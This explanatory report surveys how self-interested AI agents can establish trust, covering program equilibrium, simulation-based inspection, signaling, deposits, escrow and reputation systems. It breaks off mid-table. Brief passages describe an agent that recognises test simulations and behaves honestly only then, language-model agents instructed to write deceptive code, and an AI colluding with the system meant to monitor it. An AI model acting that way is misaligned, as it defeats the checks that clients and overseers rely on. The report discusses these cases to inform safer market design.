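The two self-interested agents that swap encrypted files face the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agents meet once and choose their moves directly, both defect.

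### Cooperating only with an identical program

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that this result can change when programs can read each other. The key program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they differ. It can do this because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

If both agents submit this program, the texts match and each agent earns 3 points. If one submits anything else, the texts differ and its partner defects, so it earns at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't require future dealings, reputation or goodwill, because an agent that changes its program also changes what its partner does. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), three earlier authors,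 starting with McAfee in 1984, had described the same program.

Readable programs don't guarantee a good result, however. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither agent gains by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz also proved that identity checks can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first would average 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player would accept this because refusing would leave it with 1.

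The identity check also fails if the texts differ even trivially. Two firms might write their programs separately, and one might type an extra space. Or one might write "if the programs are identical, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". In either case both programs defect, even though their rules mean the same thing. A firm could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would have to think of them all in advance.

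Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In an early tournament, as Oesterheld remembers it, many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected.

### Simulating the other program

A program can avoid these problems by running its partner's program and copying the result, since spacing and wording don't affect what a program does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

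Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies its partner's move. If that probability is 5%, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last. The chance of reaching 100 simulations is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the chance of continuing forever is zero. When the chain stops, the innermost program cooperates and each program before it copies that move, so both agents cooperate.

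An agent that always defects against this program earns 5 points in 5% of cases and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and earn 3. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, with the earlier rounds taking place only in simulation.

A smaller probability reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain longer. The chain averages 19 simulations at 5% and 99 at 1%, which would take a lot of computation if each one ran a large language model. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise this kind of program and work out the result without running the whole chain.

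*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) addresses a harder problem that arises with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so they multiply faster than they end. The solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds they simulate. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that identity checks can.

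### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A program can also try to prove what its partner will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects.

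Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, then it can also prove *S* itself.

Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, making *S* true. Anyone can prove this by reading the two programs, so the theorem's condition holds and *S* has a proof. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

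This argument assumes an unlimited search. Real programs can examine only proofs up to some length, but a version of the theorem still holds if that length is great enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory for programs with this limit in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

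Unlike the identity check, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Proof-based programs can also cooperate with Oesterheld's simulating program. In the simplest case, the proof-based program searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its partner will too. This is easy to prove because the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its partner. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does the simulating program.

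The programmer has to choose the right thing for the program to try to prove, though. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its partner will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same theorem, two copies of it will defect against each other.

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 5 points instead of 3. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate, so FairBot would be the better partner for a client with no means of punishing a cheat.

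### Paying to inspect a trustee

When a client pays in advance, only the client needs to inspect its partner. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied a trust game of this kind in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Alice has $100,000 in savings that she could hand to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without inspection, Alice expects to be robbed, so she keeps her money.

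Now suppose Bobble shares enough of its code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn exactly what it will do. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, but then Bobble would gain by cheating. So in the equilibrium where they do business, both sides act partly at random. Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time.

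With these numbers, neither side has a reason to change. Honesty always earns Bobble $25,000, and cheating earns it $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average. For Alice, simulating costs $7,000 and has a 7% chance of saving her $100,000, which is worth $7,000 on average. She gains $16,250 on average.

The same calculation gives the results for other prices:

| Cost of simulating | Chance that Alice simulates | Chance that Bobble cheats | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
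|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 83% | 2% | $22,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 83% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | 0% | High enough that Alice refuses | $0 | $0 |

Bobble benefits when the price of simulating it falls below $20,000, because Alice then becomes willing to deal. Any further fall benefits only Alice, because Bobble cheats less even though she doesn't simulate more often. Bobble would therefore gain by making its code just easy enough to inspect that Alice will deal, but it has no financial reason to make it easier.

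Cheap simulation doesn't guarantee a deal, either. If a simulation costs $7,000, Alice won't pay for it when she thinks Bobble is more than 72% likely to cheat, because she would expect to gain less than that from it. The two can then remain stuck without trading.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that sufficiently cheap simulation makes a better outcome possible for both sides when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games it can do harm:

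- When one player's gain is the other's loss, only the player who simulates can benefit. An example is a game in which one player wins by guessing the number that the other has chosen.
- In a game where the simulating player would otherwise get 2 points and its partner 1, the partner can commit to a tougher move, knowing that the first player can see it and will give way. The payoffs may then be reversed, even if simulation is free and optional.
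- Two people can earn 100 each from a joint business, whose profits one of them protects with a password. If the other can simulate that choice cheaply, they can learn the password and steal the money. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both lose.

### When inspection shows only the odds

Alice learned from her simulation exactly what the assistant would do. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a client may learn only how often an agent is honest. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) that such randomness can make inspection useless.

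In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She gains $20,000 if it is honest and loses the $100,000 if it cheats. She can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot and learn the probability that it will be honest. She breaks even on the loan when that probability is 100/120, or 83.3%. Once she has paid, she will accept any robot above that level, so Bob has no reason to supply a better one. But a robot that is honest 83.3% of the time leaves her no profit to cover the $2,000. She therefore has no reason to inspect it, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to deal.

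Inspection becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose a safer arrangement would gain her $10,000 if the robot is honest and lose her $25,000 if it cheats, and the robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. She then prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 88.2% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to meet that standard. At 88.2%, Alice makes about $5,900 on average, which more than covers the inspection. Bob will still sometimes send a robot that always cheats, but less often as inspection gets cheaper. A low-stake option can therefore help a client even when the client doesn't use it, because the partner must be reliable enough to earn the larger deal.

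### Inspecting a language model

The programs in these theories are short enough to analyse, but an AI translator's behaviour depends mostly on its model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. They suggest that a program could instead be a prompt that a person writes and a language model carries out. But reading the prompt, like reading the rest of an agent's code, doesn't show what the model will do.

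Simulation is more practical, because the importer can run a model without understanding it. Unlike a small first order, a simulation would also expose an agent that behaves well on small jobs and cheats on large ones. The importer could give the translator a simulated $5,000 job and see whether it delivers, without risking the money.

The importer would need many runs to detect rare cheating. An agent that cheats 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 simulations without cheating. The translator's owner may also refuse to hand over a model that contains trade secrets. If the importer has to send its tests to the owner's server instead, the owner can see them and make sure the agent behaves during testing.

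Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the owner might also supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it. Hardware attestation, described earlier, can confirm that the program doing the job is the one the client inspected.

Attestation doesn't help if the same program behaves differently when it recognises a test. The results for Alice and Bobble assume that the assistant can't tell a simulation from a real job, or can't act on the difference. Suppose a dishonest assistant recognises one simulation in five and behaves honestly in those. Even if Alice simulates every time, cheating succeeds one time in five and earns Bobble an average of $30,000, compared with $25,000 for honesty. With these payoffs, simulation no longer deters cheating once the assistant recognises more than one simulation in six. A client should therefore make its simulations look as much as possible like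 its real orders, including the files, prices and deadlines.

### How language models use what they learn about each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the test used ordinary game strategies, and code written to mislead a reader could be harder to judge.

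The researchers then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. But they didn't score much better than their opponents.

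The programs used their opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents adapted mostly by rewriting their own programs between rounds, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat. Readable code didn't ensure that honest agents would win in simulated populations where the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could become established, and in a game about collecting coins, agents that only maximised their score took over.

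Agents that can't read each other's code may still know how similar they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score for their partner before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but never at 100%.

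Many of the models reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice as they did. This reasoning gives weaker protection than Tennenholtz's identity check, where an agent that switches to a defecting program makes its partner defect too. A similarity score doesn't link the partner's choice to the agent's in this way, and philosophers disagree about whether it gives an agent any reason to cooperate.

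The models also trusted meaningless similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that such a score was uninformative, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. When models judged similarity themselves from a partner's answers and reasoning, they could greatly overestimate it. On a test of expert knowledge, they rated other models as highly similar even though their answers often differed. A dishonest partner could exploit these errors by supplying a false score or imitating its target's reasoning.

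Greater openness between agents can also harm the people who rely on them. Duclaux and colleagues modelled agents with partial information about each other, and found that the agents cooperated more when they had more information. They warn that this cooperation could be collusion, for example between an AI system and another meant to monitor it. If the importer hires a second agent to check the translations, the two agents could agree to pass bad work and share the savings. The importer should therefore ask to inspect both agents, but keep them from inspecting each other.

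## Signals, deposits and intermediaries

Many sellers won't let a stranger inspect their code. A trustworthy seller can still set itself apart by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile for an untrustworthy one, which economists call signaling. If no good signal is available, the seller can put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats, or both sides can hand part of the deal to a third party.

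### When a signal is credible

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence set out the condition for a credible signal, using education as his example. If able people find a degree easier to earn than others do, employers can infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

Let *b* be what a seller gains when clients believe it is trustworthy. Let *c*₁ be the cost of the signal to a trustworthy seller and *c*₂ its cost to an untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy seller will send the signal if

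*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂

Suppose a marketplace runs a supervised exam in legal Vietnamese. A good translator spends $20 to pass, while a bad one spends $200 on repeated attempts. If a pass brings in $100 of extra profit, only the good translator will take the exam. If it brings in $500, both will, and clients can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart. A certificate that works in a market for small jobs may therefore fail in a market for large ones, where a pass is worth more.

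An exam that cost every translator $150 would also be useless, because nobody would take it if the benefit were $100 and everybody would if it were $500. The signal has to cost the two types different amounts.

Trustworthy and untrustworthy partners can make a promise such as "we check every file" with equal ease, and both will if clients believe it. A careful client should therefore give it little weight, but people often believe such promises anyway. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a promise of this kind made participants who hadn't been lied to far more willing to pass on their money.

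A promise becomes a signal when somebody can enforce it. Suppose, as before, that good translators fail on 5% of jobs and bad ones on half. Translators can guarantee a refund of the $60 fee if a job fails, and the marketplace enforces the guarantee. On average, it costs a good translator $3 a job and a bad one $30. If offering it raises profits by $10 a job before refunds, only good translators will offer it.

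### What taxi drivers look for

Taxi drivers in dangerous cities have to judge strangers within seconds, and robbers try to look like ordinary passengers. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill interviewed more than 100 drivers in Belfast and New York about how they decide whom to pick up. According to Möllering (2006), in *Book review*, drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, people travelling alone to groups, and callers to people who hailed them in the street. They also preferred passengers who seemed calm and absorbed in their own affairs to those who asked a lot of questions.

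Gambetta and Hamill concluded that drivers rely more on signs that are hard to fake. A robber can smile as easily as anyone else, but a young man can't easily pass for an old woman. (A well-written seller profile is now about as easy to fake as a smile, because a language model can produce one in seconds.)

The meaning of a sign also depends on the place. Möllering picks out two surprising examples: Belfast drivers were suspicious of anyone sober on a Saturday night, and New York drivers particularly dreaded teenage girls.

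Drivers found signs much more reliable together. Suppose 90% of genuine passengers show a certain sign and 30% of robbers manage to fake it. Seeing the sign triples the odds that a passenger is genuine, and seeing a second, independent sign of the same strength triples them again, to nine times the original odds. But if any robber who can fake the first sign can also fake the second, the second adds nothing.

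Even when drivers combined several signs, they sorted passengers imperfectly. Möllering argues that the theory therefore misses the most interesting part of the drivers' experience, how they manage to trust passengers when the signs are inconclusive. Many drivers said they relied on gut feeling. The interviews show which signs drivers said they used, but not how often their judgements were right.

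Judging by signs is unfair to honest people who have the wrong ones. Taxi drivers preferred white passengers to black ones, and passengers can't change their race. Gambetta and Hamill mention a black academic who waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get taxis to stop. A robber could cheaply buy the same newspaper, so it may persuade a driver to look more closely at a passenger but shouldn't be enough to earn the driver's trust.

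### Hostages and bonds

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered a kidnapper who wants to free a captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The kidnapper has little reason to trust a promise of silence, because the captive will have no reason to keep it once free. Schelling suggested that the captive could confess to a crime, so that the kidnapper could retaliate if the captive talked. The secret serves as a hostage, something valuable that a person puts in another's power to make a promise believable.

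In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applies the idea to trade. Firms mainly need such commitments when one of them makes a specialised investment that it can't reverse. For example, a supplier might build a machine that makes parts for only one customer, who could then demand a lower price. The customer can reassure the supplier by paying for part of the machine in advance. Williamson contrasts these commitments, which protect a relationship, with threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

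A hostage works best if it is worth a lot to its owner and little to whoever holds it. If it is valuable to the holder, the holder can profit by inventing a breach and keeping it.

A bond is a sum of money that its owner deposits and forfeits if a breach is proven. Blockchain systems call the deposit a stake and the forfeiture slashing. Like other penalties, a bond deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of proof at least equals the gain from cheating. If a translator would gain $38 by cheating on a job and the importer can prove half of all such breaches, the deposit must be at least $76. If the importer could prove only one breach in ten, the deposit would have to be at least $380.

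A deposit can do more than deter cheating. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on the subject, notes that a hostage can also compensate the victim of a breach and signal what kind of partner is offering it. With a $76 deposit, an honest translator expects to get all of its money back, while one that plans to cheat expects to lose $38. Being willing to post the deposit is therefore some evidence of honesty, though a translator that refuses may simply lack the money.

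### When honest parties lose their deposits

The calculation changes if an honest translator may also lose its deposit. A judge might mistake a server crash for fraud, or believe a client that lies about the work. Let *e* be the chance that an honest translator forfeits its deposit on a job. Honesty no longer avoids the penalty altogether, so a deposit of *B* dollars deters cheating only through the difference between a cheat's chance of losing it and an honest translator's:

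(0.5 − *e*)*B* ≥ 38

| Chance that an honest translator loses its deposit | Deposit needed | Honest translator's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $76 | $0 |
| 5% | $84 | $4.20 |
| 10% | $95 | $9.50 |
| 20% | $127 | $25 |

At an error rate of 20%, an honest translator that makes $20 profit a job would lose money by taking part, so it would leave or raise its price. If the judge found honest translators guilty half the time, no deposit of any size would work, because cheating wouldn't raise the risk of losing the deposit. Spending money on better evidence can therefore help more than demanding a larger deposit.

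Clients can also abuse deposits. Suppose the importer receives the whole $84 whenever a judge rules against the translator. If the judge upholds 5% of false complaints, each one earns the importer $4.20 on average. A marketplace can reduce this temptation by charging for complaints that fail, or by giving the client only enough to cover its loss and keeping the rest.

Deposits tie up money even when the judge is perfect. A translator with 100 jobs under way would have to lock up $7,600, which may be easy for a well-funded fraudster but impossible for a small honest firm. Gatta and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their model, where a larger stake makes cheating less attractive but raises the cost of operating honestly. This can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

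### Escrow and mediation

Unlike a bond, which puts the translator's money at risk, escrow protects the client's money. The importer pays its $60 to a third party, which releases the money to the translator once the importer accepts the work. The translator can see that the money is there before starting, but can't take it without delivering.

Escrow may only reverse the problem, though. If the importer alone decides whether to accept the work, it can reject a good translation, keep a copy and take back its $60. A neutral judge can prevent this. The $60 also doesn't cover the cost of a mistranslated clause discovered two years later. The importer would need a deposit or insurance for that.

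A mediator goes further than a judge, because both sides let it carry out the deal. In the example of agents that want to swap encrypted files, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before, a mediator offers to act for either agent under a published rule. If both sign up, it cooperates on behalf of both, and if only one signs up, it defects on that agent's behalf. The table shows what an agent earns.

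| What the other agent does | Cooperate directly | Defect directly | Use the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates directly | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects directly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the mediator | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Using the mediator earns an agent at least as much as acting directly, whatever the other agent does. If both agents see this and sign up, each gets 3 points, even if both are selfish and will never meet again. In practice, each agent could send the mediator its file and the key that opens it. The mediator would pass these on only after receiving them from both agents, so neither could take the other's file and withhold its own.

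The agents no longer need to trust each other, but both have to trust the mediator to follow its rule, keep the keys safe and show no favour. The mediator must also be able to tell if one of them sends a file full of nonsense. This is still an improvement if the mediator is easier to judge than the agents. A mediator that handles thousands of deals has a lot of business to lose, and a client can investigate it once instead of checking every new seller.

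### An escrow standard for AI agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in February, proposes a standard escrow contract for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each job has a client, a provider that does the work, and an evaluator that decides whether the provider gets paid. The client names the evaluator and sets a deadline when it creates the job. Once the client and provider have agreed on a price, the client locks the payment in the contract. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash.

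| What happens next | Who can make it happen | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator approves the submitted work | The evaluator only | The provider, less any fees |
| The evaluator rejects the job, before or after the work arrives | The evaluator only | The client |
| The deadline passes without a decision | Anyone, as the draft recommends | The client |

After paying in, the client can't withdraw the money on its own, so the provider can begin work without fearing that the payment will vanish. But Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes. The draft includes no appeal. If the evaluator does nothing, the client gets its money back at the deadline, even if the provider submitted good work. A provider should check who the evaluator is and whether the deadline leaves enough time for a decision.

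The evaluator can be another program. That suits a job whose result software can verify, such as a mathematical proof, but no simple program can decide whether a translated lease is accurate. The client can also name itself as evaluator, which brings back the risk that it will reject good work and keep it without paying. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant asked why a satisfied client can't release the payment itself, which would be faster and more private. A rule that let the client approve work but not reject it would allow this without putting the provider at risk.

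For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues suggest using evaluators with a good reputation or a stake of their own. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion points out that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. For example, a translator that submitted nonsense for a $60 job might pay an evaluator almost $60 to approve it. If the bribe had a one-in-five chance of being proven, the evaluator would need at least $300 at stake, and far more if the same stake covered 50 jobs at once. The participant also proposes choosing evaluators partly at random, with better odds for those with larger stakes, so that a client can't pick a friend. A client that secretly controlled 30% of all the stakes would still get its own evaluator about 30% of the time.

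The parties also have to trust the contract's code and whoever can change it. The draft lets a client attach extra code, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block approval until the deadline, when the money returns to the client. The draft tells clients to choose hooks carefully, but providers have at least as much reason to check them.

In the draft's sample code, an administrator can replace the contract's program and change the fees, up to 100% of the payment, while a job is under way. The written standard requires the client to confirm the price when paying, so that nobody can raise it at the last moment, but the sample code leaves out this check. A firm that uses such a contract should therefore read the version it is dealing with and find out who controls it.

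### Whether safeguards displace trust

Some researchers object that safeguards stop trust from developing. Malhotra and Murnighan's experiments support this, since people credited binding contracts for their partner's cooperation. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* gives the example of two competitors that agree to avoid a cheap but polluting process. If the agreement is binding, each can attribute the other's restraint to the contract.

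When a partner has posted a large deposit, good performance is often no evidence of honesty. Suppose 80% of translators are honest and a large deposit makes all of them deliver. After ten successful jobs, an importer should still put the chance that its translator is honest at 80%, because a dishonest one would also have delivered.

Research on real firms suggests the opposite. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports on a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who found evidence that formal contracts support close working relationships rather than replace them. One likely reason is that a clear contract settles what each side owes, so fewer misunderstandings look like cheating. But firms that already trust each other may also be more willing to work out a detailed contract, in which case the trust came first.

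People may also work less willingly for someone who controls them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which a principal could require a minimum performance before an agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

In one version of the game, the agent has 120 units and the principal receives two for every unit the agent gives up. The principal can force the agent to give at least 10. A selfish agent who would have given nothing now gives 10, and the principal gains 20. But if a generous agent who would have given 30 also drops to 10, the principal loses 40. With these two types, control raises the principal's average return only if more than two-thirds of agents are selfish. If the generous agent drops only to 25, the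 principal loses 10, and control raises the average return as long as more than a third are selfish.

Later experiments suggest that the drop is real but usually too small to make control a mistake. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated this version and again found hidden costs, but described their attempt as an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four more repetitions with 476 participants, using the low and medium minimums from the original study. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to significantly undermine the benefits of control.

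Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave participants the original study's questionnaire about imaginary workplaces and got similar answers. To find out why these answers differed from the participants' behaviour, they ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this group, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control more when acting on the resentment costs them nothing, so a survey of freelancers could exaggerate how badly they would respond to a deposit or an inspection.

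The owner of an AI agent might take offence if a client demanded a deposit from them alone. A marketplace can avoid this by requiring the same deposit from every seller, though clients learn less from a compulsory deposit than from one a seller offers voluntarily.

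## Turning past conduct into a reputation

Deposits and escrow protect a client in a single deal, while a reputation system lets a party's conduct in one deal affect its later ones. As Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe it, parties rate each other after a transaction, and the system combines the ratings into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with them. The designer has to decide what to record, who may report, how to combine the reports and what to show.

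### What to record and who may report

The simplest record is whether each job succeeded or failed, but many jobs fall in between. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) lets a client split its report, so that a job it was half satisfied with counts as half a success and half a failure. For AI agents, *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes storing the verdict along with the task, the date, how the work was checked, and any later dispute or reversal.

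Clients' ratings measure satisfaction, which depends on price as well as the quality of the work. *Harvesting Ratings*, which models online marketplaces, assumes that only some buyers find it worthwhile to leave a rating and that ratings reflect value for money. A seller could therefore earn better ratings for the same work by charging less.

When eBay introduced ratings in 1996, any member could comment on any other. By 2000 it accepted ratings only from the two parties to a completed transaction. That rule keeps out strangers with a grudge, but not friends who trade with each other to collect praise. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales.

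Leaving a rating takes effort and mostly helps other people, yet many traders do it. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found that about 70% of eBay traders left ratings in 2006 and 2007. However, dissatisfied buyers seem more likely to stay silent. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of eBay transactions, but in their own American sample, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn. An AI agent could file a report after every job with almost no effort, so a marketplace for agents could require one and avoid this bias.

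### Combining the reports

Jøsang and Ismail's formula turns a record into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

| Good jobs | Bad jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.89 |

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the marketplace initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In effect, each agent begins with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. These imaginary jobs matter less as the real record grows, so the agent with 100 jobs has a score closer to its actual success rate of 90%. A marketplace with more information about its newcomers could start them at a score other than 0.50.

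A client can compare this score with its break-even belief. For the $60 job worth $100 to the importer, the break-even belief was 60%, so both experienced agents would qualify. The comparison assumes that the next job resembles the earlier ones and that the agent hasn't changed.

Jøsang and Ismail give old reports less weight because a partner's conduct can change. The marketplace might multiply both running totals by 0.9 before adding each new report. Suppose a translator completes 90 jobs, then its owner switches to a cheaper model and the next ten jobs all fail. The score is still 0.89 if every report counts equally, but it falls to 0.37 with the discount.

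Discounting also throws away good evidence. At a factor of 0.9, an endless run of successes counts as only ten jobs, so no agent can score above 0.92, and a single accidental failure lowers that top score to 0.83. A slower discount would suit human freelancers, whose habits change gradually. For AI agents, a marketplace could keep the discount slow and apply a large one whenever an owner changes the model, if it can detect the change.

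Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to reports about valuable deals. If a translator delivers 50 jobs at $60 each and then steals $5,000, their unweighted score is 0.96. If the $5,000 theft counts as 83 failed $60 jobs, the score drops to 0.38. The lower score warns later clients, but it doesn't help the client who paid the $5,000.

### Weighting reports by who makes them

A report from a known cheat should count for less than one from a reliable client. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applies this principle to file-sharing networks, where some users were sending out fake files. A user's standing depends on how much other users trust them, and each opinion counts in proportion to the standing of the user who gives it. The standings therefore depend on one another, but a computer can work them out by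 repeating a simple calculation.

Suppose agents A, B and C hire one another, and each reports on ten successful jobs:

| | Jobs done by A | Jobs done by B | Jobs done by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by A | – | 10 | 0 |
| Reported by B | 6 | – | 4 |
| Reported by C | 7 | 3 | – |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 4 |

The calculation starts by giving each agent a third of the total standing. Each then passes its standing on in proportion to its reports, so A receives 60% of B's third and 70% of C's third. After this first pass, A and B each have 43% and C has 13%. The second pass uses these figures as weights, which gives A 35%, B 47% and C 17%. After more passes, the figures settle at 38.6% for A, 43.9% for B and 17.5% for C.

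A and B have the same number of good reports, but B ranks higher because most of its good reports come from A, while over half of A's come from C, whose work the others seldom praise.

Before calculating these shares, EigenTrust subtracts each rater's bad experiences with a party from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. Each rater has only its own standing to hand out, so it can't gain influence by filing thousands of reports. A group that praised only its own members could still trap any standing that reached it. To prevent this, every pass sends a fixed share of the total to a few parties the designer already trusts, such as the network's founders. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, the system greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of users were conspiring against it. That protection fails if one of the trusted parties joins the conspiracy.

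EigenTrust assumes that parties who provide good service also report honestly. This is reasonable for people who share files for free, but a competent translator has a motive to criticise its rivals. The scores are also relative, so somebody ranks first even in a market full of cheats. The importer therefore can't compare a score with its break-even belief.

### What to show clients

A single number can hide differences that matter to a client. Under the Beta formula, an agent with four good jobs and no bad ones scores 0.83, the same as an agent with nine good and one bad. A marketplace should therefore show the number of jobs next to the score.

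eBay's main score was the number of members who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. A seller with 2,000 positive and 100 negative ratings scored 1,900, while one with 500 positive ratings and no negative ones scored 500. The score also mixed ratings earned as a buyer with those earned as a seller, so someone could build it up by paying promptly for cheap postcards and then start selling expensive cameras.

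*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studies a freelance marketplace with a more careful design. The marketplace weighted each rating by the value of the project and displayed a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score.

### Judging those who refuse to help

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that works through reputation. One party helps another, and a third party that hears about it later helps the first. In the standard model, a donor can give up a small amount, such as $1, to give a recipient a larger one, such as $3. The two may never meet again, so the donor gains only if its generosity makes others more willing to help it.

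The simplest rule, image scoring, raises a donor's standing when the donor helps and lowers it when the donor refuses, whoever the recipient is. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found this rule unstable. When a known cheat asks for help, a donor that refuses saves $1 but loses standing, and may then miss out on $3 from the next donor. A self-interested donor will therefore help the cheat. If everyone reasons this way, cheats receive as much help as anyone else, and a bad reputation no longer deters them.

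More stable rules also consider the recipient's standing. Two well-known ones are simple standing and stern judging:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a party in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a party in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
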